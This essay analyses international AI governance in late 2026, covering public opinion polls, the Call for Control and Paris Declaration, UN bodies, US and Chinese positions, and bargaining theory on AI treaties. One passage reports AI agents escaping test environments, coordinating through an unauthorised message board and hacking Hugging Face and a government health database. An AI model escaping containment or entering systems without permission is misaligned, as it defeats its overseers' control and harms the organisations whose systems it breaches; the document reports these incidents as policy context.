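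The test suggests that the mismatch in the American backlash extends beyond data centres, because losing control of AI, the danger that most needs a treaty, is also the one that moves people least when campaigners describe it. The test does not show that fear of losing control is falling, because it compared messages with one another and did not put the same question to comparable samples at different times. Nor does it show that people oppose a pause, since a message can fail to move someone who would still vote for the policy.

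### What would people give up?

Most polls on AI rules do not mention trade-offs, so they do not show whether people who say they want safety tests would still want them if testing delayed the next model by a year or meant that a neighbouring country got it first.

A few survey questions do mention a cost of regulation. Quinnipiac's question about independent safety standards mentioned slower development, and Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment included a similar trade-off between safety and innovation. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme that surveyed several countries in April 2025, reports that citizens do not want governments to weaken AI rules to promote innovation. But "innovation" and "development" are abstract, and few people can tell what they would personally lose if either slowed.

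Researchers could measure how cost affects support for AI rules by adding a cost to the kind of experiment Gallego and colleagues ran. Michael Bechtel and Kenneth Scheve did this for climate agreements in a 2013 study of France, Germany, Britain and the United States. Support rose when more countries took part and fell clearly as the cost to each household increased.

The relevant trade-off for AI would differ between countries. Americans might weigh an agreement against slower growth or a narrower lead over China, while Indians or Nigerians might weigh it against a delay in getting cheap medical or farming tools. The weaker preference for safety in India suggests that support there could fall faster as the drawbacks grow. But a limit on only the largest models would affect most Indians little if they kept the smaller tools they already use.

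## Where do governments stand on international AI rules?

As of early December 2026, no treaty limits the development of frontier AI. At least 24 governments have signed calls for common testing and incident reporting, while many others mainly want help to build and use AI themselves. The United States, home to most of the leading developers, opposes new global controls. Some of these positions match public opinion at home, and others contradict it.

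Speakers mentioned AI in 128 of the 194 statements at the UN General Assembly's opening debate in September 2026, up from five in 2022, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). Speeches commit governments to little, so signatures on international AI texts are somewhat better evidence of what a government will accept, although most of those texts are not binding.

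### What governments have signed

| Text | Backers | Legal force | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention, 2024 | European and other states | Binds states that ratify it | Protecting human rights and democracy |
| Pax Silica declaration, December 2025 | 24, led by the United States | None | Securing supplies of chips and minerals |
| AI Opportunity statement, June 2026 | The United States and 34 others | None | Growth through AI |
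| World AI Cooperation Organization, July 2026 | 29 countries, led by China | Founds an organisation | Cooperation and access to AI |
| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, September 2026 | 22 leaders | None | Testing, reporting and perhaps a new institution |
| Paris Declaration, November 2026 | 18 leaders and 11 company heads | None | Common evaluation, reporting and shutdown mechanisms |

The Council of Europe's AI convention legally requires states that ratify it to assess the risks that AI systems pose to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, give people a way to challenge harmful uses, and consider whether some uses need a moratorium or ban. Countries outside Europe can join, and Canada and Japan signed in 2025. But the duties apply mainly to public authorities and companies acting for them, and each state chooses how to deal with the rest of the private sector. The convention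 also exempts national security and most research on unreleased systems, so it would hardly affect a company training a new frontier model.

On 21 September, Finland and Norway launched the Call for Control, which deals directly with frontier models. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) lists leaders from 20 countries and the head of the European Commission as signatories. Most are European, but the leaders of Australia, Canada, Kenya, Singapore and South Africa also signed, as did ministers from Bahrain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. The signatories want companies to test models before release and give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks, and they want governments to share reports of serious incidents.

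The leaders' third and most ambitious request is for UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when a model crosses a capability threshold. It would resemble the standing body that da Rui and Fournes want, but the leaders have agreed only to explore it and propose no cap or pause. The American and Chinese leaders did not sign.

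Companies joined governments in signing the Paris Declaration on 9 November. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments, including Britain, France and Japan, and nine companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, as the first signatories. The American and Chinese governments again did not sign, nor did Google, Meta or any Chinese developer. The companies promised to keep the ability to shut down their models, including during training and internal use.

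The signatories also promised to follow safety standards that national authorities set or recognise. How much this requires of a company therefore depends on its own government, and federal policy in the United States is mostly voluntary. On incident reporting, the signatories agreed only to explore whether a new mechanism would help. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA thinks the text is too weak.

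By 23 November, 18 leaders and 11 company heads had signed the document, and President Macron was arguing that companies should have to accept its principles before they could sell in a market, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). If the European Union required this, it could influence American developers without Washington's consent, but it would risk American retaliation.

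### The UN panel and the first Global Dialogue

The UN has created two AI bodies that any member state can use, but neither can make binding rules. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members from all the UN's regions and is led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a forum where governments meet with companies, researchers and civil society groups.

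The panel presented its first report at the Dialogue's opening session in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, a Brookings Institution briefing (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), summarises the report's findings. The United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15%. The length of the software tasks that AI agents can handle doubles roughly every four to seven months, while reliable methods of controlling them lag behind. The panel's leaders made no policy recommendations because they thought this would politicise its evidence.

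All 193 member states could take part in the Dialogue, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres later said that 111 of the countries there had never joined a discussion on AI. The organisers had spent six months consulting and received more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, which means helping poorer countries gain the computing power, skills and institutions to use and govern AI. Most other groups ranked safety first.

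That ranking probably depends a lot on which countries belong to the UN. The UN's main bloc of developing countries, the Group of 77, has more than 130 members, so a count that treats governments equally will tend to reflect their priorities. A government that ranks capacity above safety rules may still want both, since a ranking forces it to put one first.

The two aims also overlap. A brief the panel published in November notes that AI models can be less safe in many languages, from African languages to Caribbean creoles. A country with its own testers could find such failures itself instead of having to trust the company. Poorer governments might therefore accept a safety agreement more readily if it paid for testing laboratories.

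Guterres tried to combine the two aims at a summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, on 23 November. He asked member states to agree a common framework for managing AI risks, with independent evaluation of advanced models and support to help every country apply it. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) adds that he wanted the framework within a year. Participants also proposed shared regional pools of the specialised chips that run AI.

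Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, wanted something more concrete. Asked whether her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off a company's models in an emergency, she said, "It has to be a condition of the sale". She also agreed that a laboratory should pay if one of its AI agents hacked a bank in Barbados. Small states can demand such terms without slowing anyone's research, but Barbados is a tiny market and would have much more leverage if the whole Caribbean demanded them together.

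The timetable is fragile because Guterres leaves office at the end of December and the General Assembly has so far approved only one more session of the Dialogue, in New York in May 2027. The panel has a three-year mandate.

Talks on autonomous weapons are separate and have more definite aims. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) describes a group of government experts working towards a binding instrument on weapons that break the laws of war. Even if they succeed, the instrument would not restrict the civilian models that most worry campaigners such as PauseAI.

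### What the United States and China want

President Trump told the UN General Assembly on 22 September that the United States would take no part in a "globalist scheme" for controlling AI, according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026). The next day his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned the Security Council that dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

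US domestic policy is similar. An executive order in June set up a voluntary scheme for developers to give the government up to 30 days' access to a model before release, and it ruled out mandatory licences. In September, several AI executives whom Trump had brought together signed an agreement based mainly on self-regulation, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026).

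American opposition matters particularly in the Security Council, the one UN body that can impose duties on every member state. France held the Council's first meeting on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI while chairing it. But the United States is one of five permanent members that can veto a resolution, so the Council cannot bind American developers if the US government objects.

The administration does make agreements on AI when it favours their aims. Pax Silica, which the State Department coordinates, is meant to secure supplies of chips, AI infrastructure and rare earths. Ten new partners joined in June, including Argentina, Germany, Greece, Kazakhstan, the Netherlands and the EU. That month, 34 other countries joined the United States in a statement favouring a pro-growth approach to AI.

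The United States has also made a narrow safety deal with China, its main rival. After a summit in Washington, the two countries agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and scheduled a dialogue on AI for November (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*). Such a channel doesn't limit what either country builds, but it could help them avoid mistaking an accident for an attack. The US administration evidently objects more to global institutions than to cooperation in general.

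China presents itself as the supporter of international cooperation. It proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization in 2025, and 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai in July 2026. Such agreements are normally treaties, so this may be the most formal new AI instrument of the year. The organisation's stated aims include safe AI, but much of what China offers is practical help. In the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, Qi and Yin (2026, *US AI take-sides push risks tech split*) mention 5,000 training places for developing countries over five years. Such help suits governments that rank capacity-building first.

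China does not oppose international oversight within the UN, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026). But its UN ambassador, Fu Cong, stressed every country's right to choose its own AI technology and warned against technological cliques. He also called for more open-source models, which others can download and modify. Chinese companies release many of these, and once such a model is public, no regulator can recall every copy. So China could support a UN body and still resist the controls that the Call for Control implies.

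Competition between the two countries may force others to choose. According to a Reuters report cited by Global Times, the State Department drafted a letter warning signatories of the June statement that they could not also join "duplicative initiatives" with conflicting expectations. An American official said this meant countries couldn't have it both ways. Reuters could not establish when, or in what form, the department would send the letter.

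For now, governments can support American technology policy while disagreeing with Washington about safety. Germany, Kazakhstan, the Netherlands and the EU joined Pax Silica in June, and their leaders signed the Call for Control three months later.

### What other governments told the UN in September

Many governments outside the leading AI powers said they wanted a say in the rules, but gave different reasons. Jahangir and Hendrix (2026) collected the governments' statements in *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN*.

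Türkiye made the strongest demand. President Erdoğan called a common legal framework "long overdue" and urged governments to move faster towards a UN convention on AI. Türkiye's foreign minister signed the Call for Control the same week, so the country supports both a binding treaty and a softer first step. Brazil's president, Lula da Silva, also wanted AI and large technology companies to be regulated, but did not sign the Call.

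Nigeria objected to starting the debate with AI's risks. "We refuse to surrender our technological future to paranoia," Vice President Kashim Shettima said on behalf of President Tinubu. He acknowledged that people could use AI to wage war, but stressed what it could do for health care, schools and farms. He didn't rule out safety rules, but he criticized a debate in which countries that already have AI decide how dangerous it would be for others to get it.

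Pakistan made a similar point in more detail. Its foreign minister, Mohammad Ishaq Dar, told the Security Council that his government took calls to pace frontier AI seriously, but that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping". If the United States and China agreed to stop at today's level, their companies would keep their lead, and a cap might prevent anyone else from catching up. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has faced this complaint for decades because it lets five states keep nuclear weapons but forbids other members from having them. In return, it promised those other members help with civilian nuclear power. An AI agreement could similarly offer access to computing power and smaller models.

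India's foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, defended the right of each nation "to shape its ecosystem" with its own models and goals. India has a large software industry and hopes to build competitive models, so a limit on capabilities could restrict its own companies. Russia's deputy ambassador wanted states to set controls nationally and governments to hold dialogue by consensus, according to Xinhua's Chinese-language report on the Security Council meeting.

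Argentina's President Milei opposed early regulation on principle, saying that government control over innovation would let some people limit what everyone else could create. He promised companies tax incentives and limited liability when they use AI agents. Mottley takes almost the opposite position, that a laboratory should pay for the harm its agents cause.

Several other leaders focused on access to AI. Bangladesh's prime minister asked for technology transfer and affordable tools, while South Korea's president proposed a Global AI Hub to share the basic benefits of AI. South Africa and the Democratic Republic of Congo linked their claims to the minerals the industry needs. These minerals give them some bargaining power, since a country that supplies cobalt could withhold it.

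### The companies' proposal and the official response

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that developers agree on common capability limits and stay below them until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to reach a concrete milestone. Fauchet reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, quickly endorsed the proposal. It is closer to pacing than anything in the Call for Control or the Paris Declaration.

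The proposed agreement is between companies, so it would not need a treaty, but it would probably need governments' help. Competitors who agree to restrict what they develop may break antitrust law, and American companies would want assurance that the Justice Department would not sue. They would also need a way to check one another's compliance. Any developer that stayed out, in China or elsewhere, could overtake those who joined.

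Governments have already disagreed about similar appeals. In September, Altman and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, asked the Security Council for international safeguards. According to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), Altman asked for common standards for measuring capabilities and fast reporting of incidents. Amodei suggested starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, along with ways for states to verify what models can do.

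Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, agreed with the company leaders and said Britain would seek a single set of global standards when it leads the G20 in 2027. Kratsios replied that worries about control were no reason to pause development or create new global structures, according to ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). The American government has thus rejected the general idea behind Pachocki's proposal, but its position would not prevent companies from limiting themselves.

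### Do governments follow their publics?

If public worry determined government positions, governments would sign up to controls where the public was worried. For 13 countries, the table shows the share of adults who told Pew in 2025 that they were mainly concerned about AI, and whether a leader or minister was on the original list of signatories to the Call for Control or the Paris Declaration.

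| Country | Mainly concerned | Signed | Government's position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 50% | Neither | Rejects global controls |
| Australia | 49% | Call | Supports testing and a possible institution |
| Brazil | 48% | Neither | Wants AI and large companies regulated |
| Canada | 45% | Both | Supports testing and shared reporting |
| Britain | 39% | Paris | Wants one set of global standards |
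| Argentina | 39% | Neither | Opposes early regulation |
| Kenya | 31% | Call | Supports testing and a possible institution |
| South Africa | 30% | Call | Wants an African role in the rules |
| Germany | 29% | Call | Supports testing and a possible institution |
| Japan | 28% | Paris | Points to existing principles |
| Nigeria | 24% | Neither | Rejects "paranoia" |
| India | 19% | Neither | Each nation should shape its own AI |
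| South Korea | 16% | Neither | Wants the benefits shared |

Australia and Canada fit the expected pattern, with worried publics and governments that support controls. Nigeria also fits, since its public is less worried and its government is wary of rules that focus first on the dangers. The United States clearly does not fit, and neither does Argentina. Germany, Japan, Kenya and South Africa all signed, although less than a third of adults in each country were mainly concerned.

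On average, 36% of adults were mainly concerned about AI in the seven countries that signed the Paris Declaration, compared with 33% in the six that did not. This gap means little because it disappears without South Korea and grows to about seven points without the United States. The comparison also leaves out other signatories, such as Spain and the Netherlands, and some governments joined the declaration after the first day.

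Concern about AI may be the wrong measure of public support for international rules, since it hardly affects whether people want them. Lundgren and Tallberg found public preferences that fit government positions in Germany, Britain and South Africa, which have signed texts asking for common standards. The fit is poor in India, where people preferred international rules but the government emphasises national choice, and in China, where people preferred national rules but the government is founding an international organisation. Americans had no clear preference, so Trump is defying them less plainly on this question than the figures on concern suggest.

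Widespread public worry is not enough to make a government support global controls, as the United States shows. A government can also sign a non-binding text without a worried public. But the comparison can't show that public opinion has no effect. Without any American worry, the administration might have opposed controls even more strongly, and a government like Kenya's might have pushed for stronger ones if its voters had demanded it.

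Changes within one country are better evidence of how public opinion affects AI policy than differences between countries. American worry about AI has hardly changed since 2023, yet the Biden administration signed the Council of Europe's AI convention and the Trump administration rejected global controls. The change of president explains this shift much better than public opinion does. A future president could reverse the policy again even if public opinion stayed the same.

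Each country's stake in the AI industry probably matters too. A government with no frontier developer gives up little by asking for tests and verification, since American companies would bear most of the burden, and it may gain influence over companies it cannot otherwise control. That would explain why so many signatories to the Call for Control are small or middle-sized states. But France and Canada signed the Paris Declaration even though they have developers of their own, and those companies, Mistral AI and Cohere, signed it too.

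AI incidents may have moved governments faster than voters did. In July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents escaped their test environments, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The leaders who signed the Call for Control in September cited AI systems that had recently got round safeguards and entered real systems. Two days later Australia's prime minister, who had signed it, disclosed that an OpenAI agent had gained access to a government database of health statistics.

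All of these positions come from speeches and non-binding texts, which require very little of a government. Macron's proposal to make market access depend on safety principles would be a harder test, because governments that supported it would have to accept fewer AI products, higher prices or a dispute with Washington.

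## Why would a weak backlash hinder AI norms and treaties?

A government that signs strict rules on AI has to get them accepted at home, which is easier when many of its voters want them. If few voters push for rules, governments will probably accept only weak ones. This argument is fairly strong for a treaty that limits frontier AI, because the United States could defeat the treaty by not joining. The argument is weaker for norms and modest agreements, which officials have often reached with little public pressure.

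### The argument, step by step

If the backlash in other countries is weaker than the American one, the argument is:

1. Frontier AI can harm people everywhere, and a state that holds back alone may fall behind its rivals, so useful rules have to bind several states.
2. Strict rules cost a government growth, investment or good relations with Washington, and it will accept those costs only if organised citizens push it to.
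3. In many countries, people like AI or have no firm view of it, and few organise against it.
4. The governments of those countries will therefore accept only weak rules.
5. Companies can move there, and too few states adopt strict rules for them to become normal practice.

Da Rui and Fournes argue for steps 1 and 2, and Kyler shares the conclusion of step 1. Step 3 comes from the polls and is only partly true, since Brazilians are about as worried as Americans. Steps 4 and 5 have to be pieced together from political scientists' work on negotiation and norms.

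If the American backlash fades, the argument is different:

1. Most of the computing power for AI, and most of the leading developers, are in the United States.
2. A limit that the United States rejects would therefore leave most of the industry unrestrained.
3. The American government opposes such limits and will change course only if opposing them costs it votes.
4. Organised opposition is the main source of that cost.
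5. If the opposition fades, the United States will accept less, and other governments will have less faith in its promises.

The first two steps come from PauseAI, which argues that an American ban alone could halt the most advanced work. Brookings' *The coming AI backlash will shape future regulation* (2025) gives some support for steps 3 and 4, finding that demands for government action have historically grown as new technologies alarmed the public. Step 5 again has to come from political science.

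Some advocates reject this focus on Washington. *Defeatism on AI regulation is counter productive*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticises the belief that only the United States can shape international law, citing the AI laws that the European Union, China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore have all passed in the past three years. These laws show that governments will regulate AI even if the United States doesn't lead. But they mostly govern what companies sell or do locally, so they would do little to restrain a company training a model in Texas.

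### Bargaining abroad and at home

*Diplomacy and domestic politics* (Putnam, 1988) compares international negotiation to a game that each leader plays at two tables. The leader bargains with foreign governments at one table and faces legislators, interest groups, officials and advisers from home at the other. A concession that makes sense internationally, such as letting energy prices rise, can end the leader's career at home.

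Each leader therefore has a range of agreements that people at home would accept, which Putnam called a "win-set". People can accept or reject a deal with or without a formal vote. If a government promises austerity in return for a loan and the trade unions refuse to cooperate, the unions have in effect rejected the deal.

Two governments can agree only on terms that both find acceptable. Before the Falklands War, one government or the other rejected several tentative deals for domestic reasons. Putnam argues that war became almost inevitable once it was clear that no deal was acceptable to both Britain and Argentina.

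The range of agreements a country will accept depends partly on how bad its people think it would be to have no agreement. Putnam expected Americans to accept fewer international agreements than people in small trading countries, because a large, self-sufficient country can more easily do without them. Consistent with this, Lundgren and Tallberg found that Americans have no clear preference for international AI rules, while Indians, South Africans and Germans do. A backlash makes having no agreement worse, at least for politicians who expect voters to blame them for it.

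Ratification rules also limit how strict an AI treaty can be. If all 100 American senators vote, a treaty needs 67 votes, so it can pass with up to 33 against. If senators were ranked by the strictest AI treaty each would accept, starting with the most reluctant, the 34th senator's limit would be the strictest treaty that could pass. A backlash that only made 60 sympathetic senators keener would not change that limit.

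No party has held 67 seats in the US Senate, the two-thirds needed to approve a treaty, since the 1960s, so an AI treaty would need votes from both parties. Polarisation is therefore a more serious risk than the national totals suggest. A president can join some agreements without the Senate, but the next president can usually leave them just as easily.

A government may also break a promise it meant to keep, because it can't get the promise accepted at home. Putnam calls this involuntary defection. In the Kennedy Round of trade talks, American negotiators agreed to abolish a customs rule, but Congress refused to abolish it. Negotiators who fear this will offer less or demand more in return. A fading American backlash would therefore weaken an AI agreement before anyone voted on it, because other governments would doubt that Congress would fund inspections or pass the necessary laws.

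A narrow range of deals that could win approval at home can also help a negotiator. During talks over the Panama Canal, American officials told the Panamanians several times that the treaty had to satisfy 67 senators. An American negotiator with few voters behind strict AI rules could use the same tactic to weaken an agreement.

### A worked example

Suppose we score AI agreements for strictness from 0 (no obligations) to 10 (a complete halt to training frontier models). Voluntary incident reporting might score 2 and compulsory independent testing 5. These numbers are only illustrative.

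A European bloc accepts agreements with a strength of 4 to 8 and rejects weaker ones because they might undercut its own laws. The United States accepts 0 to 3, or 0 to 6 if it has a strong backlash. A third state, whose public is hopeful about AI, accepts 0 to 2, or 0 to 5 if the agreement promises it access to computing power and models.

All three can agree only if the highest minimum is no greater than the lowest maximum. The highest minimum is always Europe's 4. Without an American backlash or a promise of access, the lowest maximum is 2, so there is no deal. An American backlash alone leaves it at 2, because the third state's maximum doesn't change. A promise of access alone raises it only to America's 3. With both, the lowest maximum is 5, and the three can agree on anything from 4 to 5.

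A strong backlash in the third state could have the same effect as a promise of access. Suppose it also raises that state's maximum to 5. There are then four cases.

| American backlash | Backlash abroad | Agreement among all three | Best strict agreement between two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | Strong | 4 to 5 | Europe and the United States, 4 to 6 |
| Strong | Weak | None | Europe and the United States, 4 to 6 |
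| Weak | Strong | None | Europe and the third state, 4 to 5 |
| Weak | Weak | None | None |

Neither of the two middle rows has a three-way deal, but their effects on the industry would be very different. If the American backlash is strong and the foreign one weak, Europe and the United States can still agree on rules that cover most of the world's leading developers. If the American backlash is weak and the foreign one strong, the strict agreement covers very few of them.

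Even when both are weak, the United States and the third state can agree on something between 0 and 2. Europe could join them if it lowered its minimum to 2. A weak backlash may therefore lead to weaker agreements more often than to none, and the declarations that governments have signed so far fit this pattern.

### Public pressure can also get in the way

The example assumes that a backlash only raises the strictest agreement a country will accept. A backlash might also make voters reject compromises. If angry Americans refused anything below 6 and the third state still accepted nothing above 5, no deal would be possible.

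Putnam warned that publicity can draw in people who don't much mind if talks fail. He thought this had made both sides less flexible in the Panama Canal negotiations, and it is one reason diplomats like secrecy.

He also showed that a divided country can be easier to negotiate with than a united one. Suppose voters are considering two AI agreements, one that caps the largest models and one that only requires tests.

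| Ranking, best to worst | Divided country | United country |
|---|---|---|
| Cap, no agreement, tests | 45% | 90% |
| Tests, no agreement, cap | 45% | 0% |
| Tests, cap, no agreement | 10% | 10% |

In the divided country, 55% prefer the cap to no agreement, and 55% prefer the tests to no agreement, so negotiators could get either one accepted. In the united country, everyone prefers the cap to no agreement, but only 10% would accept the tests, so negotiators have only one option. Organisers who want a treaty may therefore do better by winning over some people in many countries than nearly everyone in one.

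Milne (2011) challenged the theory in *The 1968 Paris peace negotiations*, using newly opened archives on the Vietnam talks. Leaders also have their own aims, which Putnam left out of his simplest model. President Trump might refuse a global AI agreement that most Americans and 67 senators would accept, so a wide American range makes a treaty possible but doesn't guarantee the president's support.

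### How many countries does a norm need?

Unlike a treaty, a norm can spread without being ratified. *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998) describes how this usually happens. Committed people and organisations first persuade a few states to adopt the norm. Once enough have done so, others follow quickly, often because their leaders want to look respectable to foreign governments and their own citizens. Eventually people take the norm for granted and stop arguing about it.

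Votes for women spread this way. It took more than eighty years after the Seneca Falls convention of 1848 for twenty countries to let women vote, and about 48 more did so in the next twenty years. Every country that adopted women's suffrage before 1930 had a strong domestic movement demanding it, but many that adopted it later had none.

Finnemore and Sikkink suggest that a norm rarely reaches its turning point before about a third of states have adopted it, which would be 65 of the UN's 193 members. At least 24 governments have signed calls for common testing and incident reporting of AI. Even if we generously count signing a non-binding text as adoption, about 41 more would be needed. The one-third figure is tentative and comes from only a few cases, but it suggests that campaigners don't need a strong movement in every country.

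A norm's effect also depends on which states adopt it. Finnemore and Sikkink call a state critical if the norm can't achieve its purpose without that state. For a norm against training dangerous models, the United States and China are critical, while a country with no frontier developer is not. An ambitious norm could therefore have little effect even if more than 65 countries adopted it.

Clear norms, such as a rule that companies must report a serious incident within 72 hours, tend to spread better than vague ones, such as a promise to develop AI responsibly. Norms also tend to do well when they protect vulnerable people from physical harm and the cause of the harm is easy to see. Child safety fits that description better than loss of control. In June 2026, G7 leaders called for AI suited to the age of its users and coordinated action against AI-made child sexual abuse material, according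 to Tanner and colleagues.

### Finding allies abroad

Activists whose own government ignores them can sometimes put pressure on it through other countries. They ask international organisations for help, those organisations rally foreign governments or international bodies, and these press the government that was blocking change. Political scientists call this the boomerang, and Margaret Keck and Kathryn Sikkink described it in their 1998 book *Activists Beyond Borders*, which E-International Relations' *From Transnational to Transcalar* summarises.

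American AI campaigners could try the same thing. The Trump administration is blocking them, so they might ask European groups to push for Macron's idea of making access to the European market depend on safety principles. American companies would then have a commercial reason to comply. But this works only if European voters care enough about AI safety that their governments will risk a trade dispute, so a weak backlash abroad would leave American campaigners without useful allies.

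A fading American backlash would similarly hurt campaigners in other countries. If an American company's AI agent hacked a bank in Barbados, Barbadians could press their own government to act, but it would have little power over the company. They would need American groups to take up their case with Congress.

The boomerang is probably weaker against the United States than against most governments. Its best-known successes involved pressure on countries that depended on foreign aid, trade or goodwill much more than the United States does.

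*Inverting the Boomerang* (2017) describes campaigns that also begin at the international level, when international organisations are blocked in international policy and then work through local partners. Such campaigns raise the question of whom they represent. A European group that recruited partners in Lagos or Karachi to demand a halt to frontier AI would face that question immediately, because the Nigerian and Pakistani governments already suspect that talk of risk will shut them out.

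### Whose consent matters most

The UN panel puts the United States' share of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers at about 75% and China's at about 15%. These figures match estimates for May 2025 from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, so they are probably somewhat out of date. An agreement between the two countries would have covered about 90% of that computing power, while an agreement among all other countries would have covered only about 10%.

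American companies lead by even more when computing power is counted by owner rather than by location. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the computing power of leading AI chips, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*.

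The Chinese estimate leaves out smuggled chips. Researchers cited by Epoch AI think smugglers shipped more than 100,000 advanced Nvidia chips to China in 2024. That is about 0.6% of the world total of 17.1 million H100-equivalents (a unit based on one of Nvidia's leading chips) in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. Smuggling continued in 2025 and the numbers are very uncertain, but they would have to be many times larger to change China's share much.

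American consent therefore matters far more than any other country's for a cap on frontier AI, and Chinese consent matters second most. Restraining the leading companies soon would be harder if the backlash faded in the United States than if it never grew elsewhere.

Other countries will matter more in the long run. Taiwan already matters because its company TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip, though Taiwan is not a UN member and relies on the United States for its security. Developers are also learning to get more capability from smaller models. Stanford HAI reports that OLMo 3.1 Think 32B matched Grok 4 on several benchmarks with roughly one-ninetieth as many parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. If that continues, a limit that covers only the largest computers will miss a growing number of capable systems, and countries with a small share of computing power will need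 to agree as well.

### Officials sometimes agree without public pressure

One objection is that governments have often made serious agreements with little public pressure. Da Rui and Fournes concede this about human cloning, and Putnam's main example is another case.

At a summit in Bonn in 1978, West Germany agreed to extra public spending and tax cuts worth 1% of its national income, the United States agreed to free its oil prices by the end of 1980, and Japan promised to aim for 7% growth. They did nearly all of this. Putnam found that a powerful minority inside each government already wanted the policy foreigners were demanding. The German chancellor, Helmut Schmidt, acted reluctant in public and let others push him into a policy he privately favoured. American negotiators invited their foreign counterparts to put more pressure on Washington over oil.

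There may be a similar minority on AI. Hendrix reports that industry leaders, including Anthropic's Dario Amodei, called for a slower pace after agents operated by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta got into other organisations' systems. Officials, not a mass movement, set up the new American-Chinese channel for AI incidents.

The costs of limiting frontier AI would fall on a few very rich companies, while the benefits would be spread across everyone. Putnam expected that when costs or benefits are concentrated like this, the groups with the most at stake would have special influence. Some AI companies support common rules, but the industry spent about $80 million on the midterms, and the public has no equivalent unless it organises.

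Officials can probably create incident channels and common tests without much public support. A cap that costs companies billions of dollars would be much harder to agree on quietly, because those companies would fight it in public.

### Local bans can move data centres abroad

Another objection is that the American backlash mainly changes where companies build. Steven Boykey Sidley, a technology columnist, reports in the South African site Daily Friend (2026) that at least 142 activist groups in 24 American states are campaigning against data centres and have delayed or blocked projects worth tens of billions of dollars. He thinks the industry has responded by looking for places with the fewest voters and regulators, including underwater and in space.

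Companies already had options for building data centres abroad. Epoch AI's 2025 list of planned AI supercomputers included a 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, a 3-gigawatt site in South Korea, a 1.5-gigawatt site in Saudi Arabia and 1-gigawatt sites in India and France. Companies may never build some of them, and cheap power and foreign investment explain such plans at least as well as American protests do. Still, if a town rejects a data centre and the developer builds it elsewhere, the world has just as many data centres.

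If companies can move abroad, local bans are less likely to slow AI, and the case for international rules is stronger. A weak backlash in the countries they move to also matters more. Those countries gain influence when a company needs their land and electricity, and their governments could ask for safety tests in return.

American companies are still subject to American law when they move abroad. G42, an Emirati firm, is building the Abu Dhabi campus and will run it with several American companies. The US government also controls exports of the chips. A federal rule on companies that train frontier models could therefore apply to sites that a town's building ban cannot reach.

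In March 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a national moratorium on AI data centres, according to The Washington Times, a conservative newspaper. The moratorium would stop developers from moving between American towns but leave them free to build in other countries.

### Fear of losing to China

Many critics of the backlash think it will give China the lead in AI. Sidley writes that there is "no second place" in the race, and The Washington Times says young Americans' hostility to AI helps Beijing. McBride and Thierer (2025) argue in *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties* that continued American leadership would do more for global safety than more treaties. President Trump dismissed people who warn of AI's dangers as "negative forces".

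How much a pause would hurt the United States depends on the size of its lead. In the May 2025 figures, it had five times as much computing power as China. Global AI computing power has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022, according to Stanford HAI. If the United States stopped adding chips and China grew at that rate, China would catch up in about 16 months (ln 5 ÷ ln 3.3 ≈ 1.35 years). In the ownership figures, the five American companies have about 14 times as much computing power as all Chinese companies, so catching up would take a little over two years.

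China would probably take longer, because American export controls limit the chips it can buy, and its share of computing power has been falling. Computing power isn't the only thing that determines who leads. But on these numbers, the United States could pause alone for a short time without losing its lead, but not indefinitely, which is a reason to want an agreement that binds both countries.

More seriously, an American backlash could weaken the country's bargaining position with China. If Chinese leaders expected American voters to force a slowdown anyway, they would have little reason to offer anything in return. Campaigners could avoid this by asking for limits that take effect only when China accepts the same ones. Some already think this way. In April 2026, Sanders held a forum on AI's dangers and international cooperation that included Xue Lan of Tsinghua University in Beijing.

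Such an agreement may not be close. Bremmer (2026) thinks the United States and China are heading for confrontation on AI instead of cooperation (*The world isn't governing AI fast enough*).

### Hopeful publics may want rules that bring access

A public that favours AI isn't always an obstacle. People who want AI tools may welcome a treaty that provides them, and their government can then accept safety rules in return. In the worked example, a promise of access raises the third state's maximum from 2 to 5 without making voters more afraid of AI.

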